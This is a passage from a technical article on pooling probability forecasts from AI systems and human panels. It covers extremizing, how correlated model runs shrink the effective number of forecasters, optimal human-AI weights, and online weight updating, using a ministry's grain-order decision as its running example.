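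Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this always happens. Any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated and not sharp enough. A short calculation shows why. Let P₁ and P₂ be the two forecasts, M = wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂ their average, and Y the outcome. A calibrated forecast P satisfies E[PY] = E[P²], because events given probability P happen a fraction P of the time. Substituting this for both forecasts gives

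$$E[M(Y-M)] = w(1-w)\,E[(P_1-P_2)^2].$$

If M were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree. On the whole, events therefore happen more often than the pool suggests when its forecast is high and less often when it is low.

Ranjan and Gneiting's solution is to pass the average through a curve that pushes it outwards. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives the formula, which for a yes/no event is

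$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\right),$$

where B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. Setting α = β = 1 leaves the average unchanged. In the example of the two analysts, α = β = 3 turns 80% into 94.2% and leaves 50% where it was, which is almost exactly right. In practice, the values come from fitting the curve to resolved questions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes later work in which versions of this pool were better calibrated and more accurate than the linear pool.

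The logarithmic pool doesn't solve the problem, since it also gives 80% when both analysts say 80%. It needs an exponent of 2 to reach 94%. The theorem also applies only to forecasters who are calibrated. If the ministry's AI is overconfident, averaging its forecasts with the panel's may correct some of the overconfidence, and extremizing the average would undo that correction. The ministry needs a record of resolved questions to know whether its AI is overconfident.

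### Why 100 runs are not 100 forecasters

A language model can give a different forecast each time it runs, partly because it samples its words at random and may find different articles. The ministry could run its AI 100 times at little cost. But the runs share their training and most of their evidence, so they share many errors.

Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

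$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n},$$

which is what the average of this many independent forecasts would have:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If r is 0.8, 10 runs are worth 1.22 independent forecasts and 100 runs are worth 1.25. No number of runs can be worth more than 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case.

The same formula gives the amount to extremize. If the forecasters start from 50% and see equally informative, normally distributed signals with correlation r, the correct exponent for the logarithmic pool equals the effective number of forecasters. For the ministry's two forecasts, the exponent should be 1.5 if r is one third. For 100 runs with r = 0.8, it should be 1.25. Treating the runs as independent would mean an exponent of 100, which would turn 60% into near certainty.

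Suppose the ministry pools its 100 AI runs with the forecasts of its ten panel members, and that every run gives 95% and every person gives 70%. The mean of the 110 forecasts is 92.7%, because AI runs make up 91% of the pool. The median is 95%, the same as it would be without the panel. The ministry could move the mean further towards the AI's forecast just by paying for more runs, although these would add almost no new information.

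If the panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent ones. If one person were also as accurate as one AI run, and the errors of people and AI were unrelated, the panel should get 68% of the weight and the AI 32%. The linear pool would then be 77.9%, and the ministry should keep its grain order. These assumptions probably favour the panel too much, since a run of a good AI may be more accurate than one person. But the example shows that the number of runs is a poor guide to how much weight an AI should get.

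The ministry should therefore pool the AI runs into one forecast and the panel members' forecasts into another, then combine the two. The weights can then depend on how accurate each source is and how correlated their errors are.

### What ten runs of one AI add

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to combine ten runs of a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Each run searches the news independently and gives its own probability. The paper scores each method on a past round of ForecastBench.

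| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and gives a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, then recalibration | 0.1076 |

Averaging can remove only the error that comes from differences between runs. If the variance between runs on the same question is V, the mean of ten runs should improve the Brier score by 0.9V. The observed gain of 0.0042 implies that V is about 0.0047, so a typical run is about 7 percentage points from the average of many runs. Even infinitely many runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. The remaining score comes from errors the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events.

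Asking another language model to judge the ten forecasts gave a worse result than taking their simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that the judging model gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better because it could look for new evidence, such as evidence about a base rate on which the runs disagreed. It also replaced the mean only when its confidence in the change was high.

Recalibration brought the largest gain. Alur and colleagues raised the odds of the mean forecast to the power √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. They took this value from Neyman and Roughgarden, whose recommended factor approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. But that result applies the factor to the average itself, not its odds, and it assumes experts with different evidence, while ten runs of one system have little private evidence to combine. The correction probably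 worked because language models hedge towards 50%, another reason that Alur and colleagues give. For example, a model may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%.

The best exponent in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI and 1.72 for the superforecasters. This is another reason to pool within each source first, since the ministry can then correct each source by a different amount. The ministry shouldn't copy these exponents for its own AI, because they could make its forecasts overconfident. If the AI's 95% is calibrated, for example, an exponent of √3 would raise it to 99.4%.

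These results come from a backtest, so some answers may have leaked. Alur and colleagues looked for questions with signs of leakage and replaced the forecasts on them with 50%, which worsened the Brier score by only 0.55%. Leakage that their check missed could still have improved the scores.

### Combining different models

Different models may have less in common than runs of the same model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They grouped 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they set aside the most accurate model and combined pairs of the others. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

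| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did | Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The 11 out of 16 result is less impressive than it looks, because a group counts as a success if any one of its many pairs succeeds. Peng and colleagues used the test scores to find the successful pairs, but a ministry choosing a pair in advance wouldn't have those scores. A randomly picked pair matched the best model only 28% of the time, even with fitted weights.

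Fitted weights clearly outperformed equal ones, but some of the advantage may come from how Peng and colleagues divided the data. Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. The main experiment split the parts at random, so one part of a question could be used to fit the weights and another part of the same question to test them. The fitted weights also don't have to add up to 1, which lets them correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues concluded from a control experiment that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the gains.

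Larger pools brought little further improvement. When Peng and colleagues combined three models with fitted linear weights, the number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12, but it fell back to 11 with four or five models. One would expect this if different models share many of their errors. They cite Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can add more to a pool.

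FutureEval shows that adding forecasters can also make a combined forecast worse. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its professional forecasters. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Wilson reports that in summer the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The full team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did.

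The formula for the effective number of forecasters can't explain this decline, because it assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Suppose instead that the ministry averages a good forecaster with a weaker one whose typical error is k times as large, using equal weights. The average is more accurate than the good forecaster alone only if

$$k^2+2rk<3.$$

If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the weaker one's typical error can be up to 73% larger than the better one's before an equally weighted average becomes less accurate than the better forecaster alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the limit is only 11%. Adding a weak bot that makes many of the same mistakes as the best bots is therefore likely to make an equally weighted average less accurate.

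## How much weight the human forecast should keep

A weak forecaster can make an equally weighted average less accurate than the better forecaster alone, but the weights don't have to be equal. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an equally weighted average beats the better forecaster only when the weaker one's typical error is less than 11% larger. With the best weights, that limit rises to 25%. The ministry therefore can't decide whether to keep its panel based only on whether the panel or the AI has the better record.

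### Replacement advantage and combination value

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) distinguish two quantities. The AI's replacement advantage is how much better its Brier score is than the panel's when the ministry uses each alone. Its combination value is how much the panel's score improves when the ministry mixes in the AI's forecast in the best proportion. The combination value is never negative, even when the replacement advantage is, because the ministry could always give the AI a weight of zero.

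Let h be the panel's forecast, a the AI's and y the outcome. Write d = a − h for their disagreement and e = h − y for the panel's error. A linear pool that gives the AI a weight of w forecasts h + wd, so its expected Brier score is

$$E[(e+wd)^2]=E[e^2]+2w\,E[de]+w^2E[d^2].$$

This is a parabola in w. Its lowest point, and the improvement there over the panel alone, are

$$w^*=-\frac{E[de]}{E[d^2]},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{E[de]^2}{E[d^2]}.$$

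The AI should get a positive weight if E[de] is negative, meaning its forecast tends to be below the panel's when the panel's is too high and above it when the panel's is too low. Large disagreements don't justify giving the AI any weight unless they follow this pattern.

Suppose that on the ministry's resolved questions the panel has a Brier score of 0.150, E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.01. Setting w = 1 gives the AI's own score, 0.170, so the AI's replacement advantage is −0.02. Its best weight is still 0.25, and the pool then scores 0.1475, better than either forecaster alone.

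The AI's replacement advantage equals (2w* − 1)E[d²], so the AI is the better forecaster exactly when its best weight is above one half. For a ministry that already uses the AI, the panel adds (1 − w*)²E[d²], which is positive unless the AI's best weight is exactly 1 or the two forecasts always agree.

### When a less accurate panel still earns weight

It helps to measure errors from the true probability q, meaning the chance of the event given everything that anyone could have known at the time. The outcome adds the same unpredictable amount, q(1 − q), to everyone's expected Brier score, so it doesn't affect the weights. Let σ_A and σ_H be the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the AI and the human panel, and ρ the correlation between their errors, assuming that neither is too high or too low on average. The panel's best weight is then

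$$w_H=\frac{\sigma_A^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_H^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H},$$

which is positive only if

$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}.$$

Suppose the AI's typical error is 0.08, the panel's is 0.10 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The panel's weight is then 0.0024/0.0084, or about 0.29, and pooling reduces squared error by about 11%, from 0.0064 for the AI alone to 0.0057. If the correlation is 0.8, the panel's weight is zero, because its forecasts still contain information about the event but none that would improve the AI's.

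An 11% cut in squared error is hard to detect in Brier scores. If the unpredictable part of the score is 0.10, the Brier score falls only from 0.1064 to 0.1057. The ministry would need roughly 4,600 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a study of a few hundred questions that finds no benefit from human forecasts may have been too small.

When the correlation is above 0.8, the formula gives the panel a negative weight. At 0.9 the weight is −0.4, so if the panel's forecast is 70% and the AI's is 80%, the best combined forecast is 84%. Both forecasters make much the same mistake but the panel's is larger, so the truth probably lies further from the panel's forecast than the AI's does. This correction requires knowing the correlation precisely, so a cautious ministry would use a weight of zero instead.

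The next table shows how the panel's best weight changes as the AI improves, with the panel's typical error fixed at 10 percentage points. The table shows a weight of zero where the formula gives zero or a negative number.

| AI's typical error | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| 6 points | 26% | 21% | 8% |
| 4 points | 14% | 8% | 0% |
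| 2 points | 4% | 0% | 0% |

However, the correlation will probably change, and whether it rises or falls depends on which mistakes the AI stops making. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, suppose the AI and the panel share an error with a variance of 0.0040. Each also has private errors, with a variance of 0.0024 for the AI and 0.0060 for the panel. The panel's weight is the AI's private variance divided by the sum of the two private variances, which again gives 0.29. If the AI stops making its private errors, the panel's weight falls to zero, because the panel also makes all of the AI's remaining mistakes.

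If the AI instead stops making the errors it shares with people, perhaps because it reads sources they overlook, its typical error falls from 8 points to 4.9. The panel still gets a weight of 19%, and including it reduces the AI's squared error by 19%, a larger proportion than before. An AI could become much more accurate than people and still benefit from their forecasts. If the AI were equally accurate but its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the panel's, the panel would get no weight.

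Weighting the panel's 70% by 0.29 and the AI's 95% by 0.71 gives about 88%, which would mean cancelling the grain order. But forecasters with these errors would typically disagree by about 9 points, and here the gap is 25. That suggests that either the panel or the AI has important information the other lacks, made a large error or interpreted the question differently. Because the weights are averages over many questions, the ministry should find out why the forecasts differ before applying the weights to this one.

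### Weaker models that improved the crowd's forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved yes/no questions. About 90% had an existing forecast from a prediction market or a forecasting crowd, and the rest had one from statistical models. Four language models forecast each question without seeing the existing forecast. Used alone, the best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757 after recalibration.

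Pooling the models with the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), to 0.0732. Tiwari and colleagues fitted separate weights for each source on questions that had already resolved, then recalibrated the result. Recalibration explains little of the gain, because applying the same kind of correction to the existing forecasts alone gave a score of 0.0756. When they used one set of weights for all sources, the gain fell to 1.91%.

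| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Its Brier score | Pooled with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models | 520 | 0.1737 | 0.1691 |

The models added almost nothing to Polymarket's forecasts, where the interval for the gain includes zero. Within sources, too, the models added less when participation was higher. Tiwari and colleagues sorted the market and crowd questions into four groups by how many people took part or how much money was involved. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the group with the least participation to 0.15, 0.08 and then 0.03 in the group with the most. In a simpler test on later questions, the gain shrank from 0.0020 Brier points to 0.0001.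 A likely reason is that a large crowd has already found most of what a model could add, but participation wasn't randomised, and busy markets may differ in other ways.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to when they deserved more weight. Tiwari and colleagues tested how well it distinguished questions where a model beat the existing forecast from questions where it lost. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, while an estimate based on past results scored 0.68.

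They had also set aside 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards as a final test. The gain on these questions was 0.0023 Brier points, close to the 0.0025 in the main sample, but its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. They calculated that they would need about 1,800 separate events to confirm an effect of the original size, and they had 947. The final test is therefore inconclusive, though its estimate does not suggest that the effect disappeared.

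We can learn little from the weights themselves about today's best AI systems. The four models came from the gpt-oss and Llama families, had training data that ended in 2023 or 2024, and could not search for news. Search can matter a lot, as Alur and colleagues found on 64 live market questions in August 2025. Their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Tiwari and colleagues' evidence that a clearly weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one still applies, but in the ministry's case the weaker forecaster may now be the panel.

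### How strong the human forecast is

Alur and colleagues pooled market prices with forecasts from their AI system, which could search. They fitted non-negative weights that added up to 1 on two sets of questions.

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | AI's weight | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |

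On the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but its best weight was still about a third, and the pool was more accurate than either. By the formulas above, the AI's deficit of 0.015 and best weight of 0.33 imply that E[d²] is about 0.044, so the pool's gain over the price should be 0.33² × 0.044, or 0.0048. The observed gain was 0.005.

On the ForecastBench questions, the market got only 0.14 of the weight (95% interval 0 to 0.58), and the pool did worse than the AI alone. By the same calculation, the best possible pool would have improved the AI's score by only about 0.0005. Alur and colleagues scored each question using weights fitted on the others, and errors in those weights probably worsened the pool's score by more than that. When the likely gain is this small, a ministry may do better using the AI alone than estimating a weight for the human forecast. Both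 results come from backtests, so leaked answers may have inflated the AI's weight.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, saved search results while the questions were still open, to avoid leaking the answers. Four models later forecast from these saved results without seeing the market price. On the last forecast for each of 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, the models' average scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. A blend with equal weights scored 0.189. A blend that gave the models only 20% of the weight scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

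Because the expected score is quadratic in the weight, these figures also give a rough estimate of the best weight, which is about −0.13 for the last forecasts and about 0.02 for forecasts at all dates. With so few questions, both estimates are compatible with zero. The models' disagreements with the market would have done almost nothing to help correct it.

We would expect this if the market price already reflected the models' information. When one forecaster has all of another's information and uses it well, their disagreement doesn't predict the better-informed forecaster's error, so E[de] is zero. A review of errors by Tao and colleagues also supports this explanation. They had an AI judge, which knew the outcomes, review the forecasts on which the models did much worse than the market. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the models had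 missed as to information they had misread. For one album, the search results projected first-week sales of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% probability to sales above 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

These were general-purpose models reading a fixed set of search results, and a system that could run more searches might have found the missing facts. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, still scored only 0.208 with the same results. The gap also varied by type of contract. On standard sports contracts, which made up more than half the forecasts, the models came within 0.004 of the market.

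A market is harder for an AI to match than a simple crowd of forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after allowing for the market's later information. Earlier work had found such groups as accurate as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd each made a single forecast and did not interact. Traders choose questions they know about, respond to each other and keep updating the price. The ministry's panel probably falls somewhere between that crowd and a market, so it deserves less weight than a busy market would when combined with the same AI.

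In some markets, combining the market's probability with a language model's forecast still predicts outcomes better than the market alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found this for bets on whether particular words would come up in companies' calls with investors. A language model can quickly read relevant text, such as earlier calls, that traders in such a narrow market may not bother to read.

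### Whether people and AI make the same mistakes

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, give the clearest case of a human forecast that added nothing to an AI's. They asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to predict how 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would rank by the amount raised. The best human ranking, by one of the investors, correlated at 0.45 with the final result, and the best AI ranking, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74. Combining the two with equal weights gave 0.67.

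Equal weights were a poor choice for two rankings of such different quality, but better weights would hardly have helped. If the ranks are treated as ordinary scores, the combined correlation of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and the AI's. With that much overlap, even the best weights would have improved on 0.74 by less than 0.01. If that correlation had been 0.2, the equal-weight combination would have reached 0.77.

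Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a much better AI makes the result worse. They acknowledge that their design made this more likely, because everyone worked from the same standard summaries. The investors could not call a founder or visit a factory, which removed the main way a less accurate person might have information the AI lacks. The ministry's panel, by contrast, may include someone who talks to grain traders across the border. The study also covered only 30 projects and tested rankings, not probabilities.

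Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, looked at overlapping errors directly. They consider a person who knows how accurate she is and how closely her forecasts follow the AI's, but not how accurate the AI is. This would be the ministry's position when it buys a new system with no record. If she knew the AI's accuracy, almost any information she lacked would be useful. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of benefiting only if

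$$\gamma<\delta\times\frac{\text{noise variance in her forecasts}}{\text{total variance of her forecasts}}.$$

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the human forecaster considers possible, and γ is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's. If noise makes up 20% of the variance in her forecasts, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. The more accurate she is, the smaller γ must be relative to δ. The condition always holds if her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, provided the AI's forecasts have some minimum relationship with the truth.

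In practice, human and AI errors are mostly positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 models with people and found an error correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench questions and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

The ForecastBench figure does not rule out giving the human forecast some weight, because it measures errors from the outcome. Both forecasters miss the unpredictable part of every outcome, which raises the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.5 measured from the true probability becomes 0.96 measured from the outcome, if the unpredictable part of the Brier score is 0.10. The panel's best weight is still 0.29, because the threshold also rises, to 0.98. The human forecasts in the ForecastBench data also had an oddly high mean squared error of 0.514 before recalibration, about twice what someone would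 get by always saying 50%. A problem with how the forecasts or outcomes were coded could have raised the correlation further.

The experiments on social science are easier to interpret, and they show that a much less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. The AI's squared error was more than twice the human one, but adding its predictions reduced the error of the recalibrated human predictions by about 3%. Byun and Wilder then prompted the AI to reason as a contrarian. Its error grew by almost a quarter, but the correlation between its errors and the human errors fell to −0.34, and the improvement from adding its predictions rose to about 6%. This was the only case in which a prompt made the correlation negative, so a ministry can't rely on prompting to make the AI's errors differ from human ones.

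### Pooling compared with letting people decide

A pool combines both forecasts with a fixed rule. In many organisations, a person instead sees the AI's answer and decides how to use it, so they can weight it differently each time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

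On average, the combination of people and AI beat people working alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

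The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations scored 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. It may also slightly overstate the shortfall, since choosing the better of two noisy results after the fact tends to favour the luckier one.

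Human forecasts may still deserve some weight in a pool despite these results. If the ministry knew the best weights, its pool would be at least as accurate on average as the AI, because it could always give the panel zero weight. There is no such guarantee when a person has the final say. The losses in these experiments show that people often choose the wrong weights, and they may do so even when their own forecasts contain useful information.

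Markets that mix people and machines are an intermediate case, in which money determines the weights. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) describe markets they ran in April 2023 on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The machines were trading algorithms trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. The table gives the average absolute distance between the final price and the outcome. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.5.

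| Field | People only | Algorithms only | People and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | not run | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Sociology | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Economics | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Psychology | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Education | not run | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Marketing | not run | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that markets combining people and algorithms consistently matched or beat markets with only one or the other, but their figures are less favourable. Adding people to the algorithms helped noticeably in three fields and hurt in two. In psychology, the mixed market did much worse than people alone and almost the same as the algorithms alone. Each algorithm had $500 to trade with and each person had $25 per market, sums that did not necessarily reflect how much information each had. With only five studies in each field, a single study could move a field's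 average by up to 0.2, so the differences between fields may be chance.

The ministry would be safer having the panel forecast before it sees the AI's number, then combining the two forecasts by a rule. That preserves whatever the panel knows without letting it overrule a better forecaster case by case. People might also contribute more by doing a different part of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate subtasks, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The panel could, for instance, phone traders and port officials about the export ban and give its notes to the AI before the AI forecasts.

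## Updating the weights, and what that rewards

The best weights depend on how accurate the panel and the AI are now, but the ministry can only estimate the weights from questions that have already resolved. Suppose it asks 20 questions a week and each takes three months to resolve. When the first results arrive, about 260 questions are still open, and the developer may be about to replace the AI that answered them, which would leave the ministry with a record of a forecaster it no longer uses.

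### How many questions it takes

Suppose the AI's Brier score is really 0.01 better than the panel's. The ministry scores both on the same questions and takes the difference each time. If those differences have a standard deviation of s and a true mean of g, a 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap after about

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{g}\right)^2=\frac{7.84\,s^2}{g^2}$$

independent questions. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.01, that is 784. At 20 a week, the ministry needs 39 weeks to ask them and another 13 for the last ones to resolve, so it learns which forecaster was better a year ago.

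Two forecasts 10 points apart on an event with an even chance produce a score difference with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the number of questions needed quadruples to about 3,100. Halving the gap in average score also quadruples the number needed. Five questions about the same harvest count as fewer than five independent questions.

Asking far more questions is one way to speed this up. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. FutureSearch had AI agents write 14,073 candidate questions and resolve the 1,499 it kept. Those were enough to rank the models reliably. In 10,000 random resamplings of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro (Brier score 0.134) always came first, and GPT-5 (0.149) came second 99.1% of the time.

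Automatic resolution also introduces errors, however. On 100 questions that an expert also resolved, the agents got four wrong. Suppose events of some kind happen 98% of the time, and one forecaster says 98% while another says 90%. If every outcome is recorded correctly, the first forecaster's expected lead is 0.0064 Brier points. If 4% are recorded wrongly, the lead shrinks to 0.0003, and at 5% the second forecaster comes out ahead. The resolving agents also ran mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, the model that won. If it makes the same mistake when forecasting and when resolving, its score will look better than it should.

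### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have known since the 1960s how to calculate optimal weights, yet a simple average often predicts better than weights estimated from past data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. In most of the explanations that *Forecast combinations* reviews, the cause is estimation error, and the ministry can calculate how much that error reduces accuracy.

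In the earlier example, the panel's Brier score is 0.150, the average squared disagreement is 0.04 and the AI's best weight is 0.25. Equal weights miss the best weight by 0.25, which raises the pool's Brier score by 0.25² × 0.04 = 0.0025. Estimating the weight from n resolved questions instead adds, on average, roughly the pool's Brier score divided by n, or 0.1475/n. The estimated weight is therefore the better choice only after about 59 resolved questions. If the best weight were 0.4, it would take about 360.

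Even when estimated weights are better, a test may not show it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated a case where the best weight was 0.25 and compared it with equal weights, using half of each sample to fit the weight and half to test it. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. A ministry that finds "no significant improvement" over equal weights has therefore learned little about whether its estimated weights are better. The paper's remedy is to fit the forecasting models and the weights together in one step, which isn't possible when some of the forecasts come from a panel of people.

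Equal weights do badly when one forecaster is much better than the rest. In the tournament on Kickstarter projects, Csaszar and colleagues also combined the top three models, all 20 models, all the people, and all the models and people together. Every combination ranked the projects less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But they identified Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best after seeing the results, and someone choosing in advance might have picked another model.

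Shrinkage is a compromise between the two approaches. The ministry moves its estimated weight ŵ part of the way towards one half:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+k}\,\hat w+\frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac12 .$$

The constant k is the number of questions that the starting assumption counts for. If the ministry thinks the best weight is typically about 0.25 away from one half, k is 59 in this example. An estimate of 0.9 from 60 questions then becomes 0.70.

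### Keeping up with a changing AI

Shrinkage deals with small samples but not with old results, which are usually handled by giving them less weight. *Forecast combinations* describes methods going back to Bates and Granger (1969) that weight each forecaster by the inverse of its recent squared error, using either only the latest results or a longer record in which older results count less. According to the paper, both approaches make the estimates noisier and work badly when nothing has changed.

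If each result counts δ times as much as the next newer one, the evidence is worth about (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) equally weighted questions. With δ = 0.98 that is 99, far too few to detect a gap of 0.01. Keeping the equivalent of 784 questions requires a δ of about 0.9975, but then the average result is 392 questions old. Each question also took three months to resolve, so the typical forecast in the record is more than seven months old.

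The inverse-error formula also works poorly for yes/no questions. In the earlier example where the AI's best weight is 0.71, the AI's Brier score is 0.1064 and the panel's is 0.1100, so the formula gives the AI a weight of only 0.508. The unpredictable part of both scores makes any two forecasters look almost equally good.

The ministry can also use the results of earlier versions, by shrinking the new version's weight towards what they suggest instead of towards one half. Suppose the old version beat the panel by 0.010 over 625 questions, with a standard error of 0.004, and past releases improved the score by 0.005 on average, give or take 0.005. The ministry's first guess for the new version is a lead of 0.015, with a standard error of 0.0064, which carries as much information as 244 questions. If the new version ties with the panel over its first 100 questions, the estimated lead falls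 to 0.011.

This assumes that the next release will resemble the previous ones, and a handful of releases gives little evidence of how much they vary. A developer can also make a model worse at forecasting while improving it at something else.

Rerunning the new version on old questions produces hundreds of results in a day, but answers may have leaked in such a backtest. Leakage usually helps the new version, so if it still fails to beat the old one, it probably isn't better. If it wins, the ministry should wait for results on live questions before deciding whether it is better. Because the ministry's AI changes every few months, it needs to keep updating the weights.

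### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Multiplicative weights is a family of methods for updating weights after every question. These methods require no assumption about how accurate the forecasters are or whether their accuracy will stay the same. The version below is called Hedge.

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. For each question, use the weighted average of the forecasts.
3. When the question resolves, calculate each forecaster's Brier score.
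4. Multiply each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × its Brier score), then go back to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate, and higher values make the weights move faster. Here are three rounds with η = 0.5, starting with the export ban.

| Question | Panel | AI | Outcome | Pool | AI's share of the weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban ends | 70% | 95% | Yes | 82.5% | 51.1% |
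| Port closes | 40% | 20% | No | 29.8% | 52.6% |
| Drought is declared | 60% | 90% | No | 75.8% | 47.0% |

After the first question, the panel's weight is exp(−0.5 × 0.09) = 0.956 and the AI's is exp(−0.5 × 0.0025) = 0.999, which gives the AI 51.1% of the total weight. The AI loses its lead on the third question, where it is confidently wrong and scores 0.81. Over the three questions, the panel's scores add up to 0.61, the AI's to 0.85 and the pool's to 0.69.

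The pool's total can never exceed that of the best single forecaster by much. This excess is called regret. With K forecasters and Brier scores,

$$L_{\text{pool}}\;\le\;\min_i L_i+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}\qquad\text{for }\eta\le\tfrac12 ,$$

where L is a total over all questions. For two forecasters and η = 0.5, the limit is 1.39 Brier points however many questions there are. Over 784 questions, that is 0.0018 per question.

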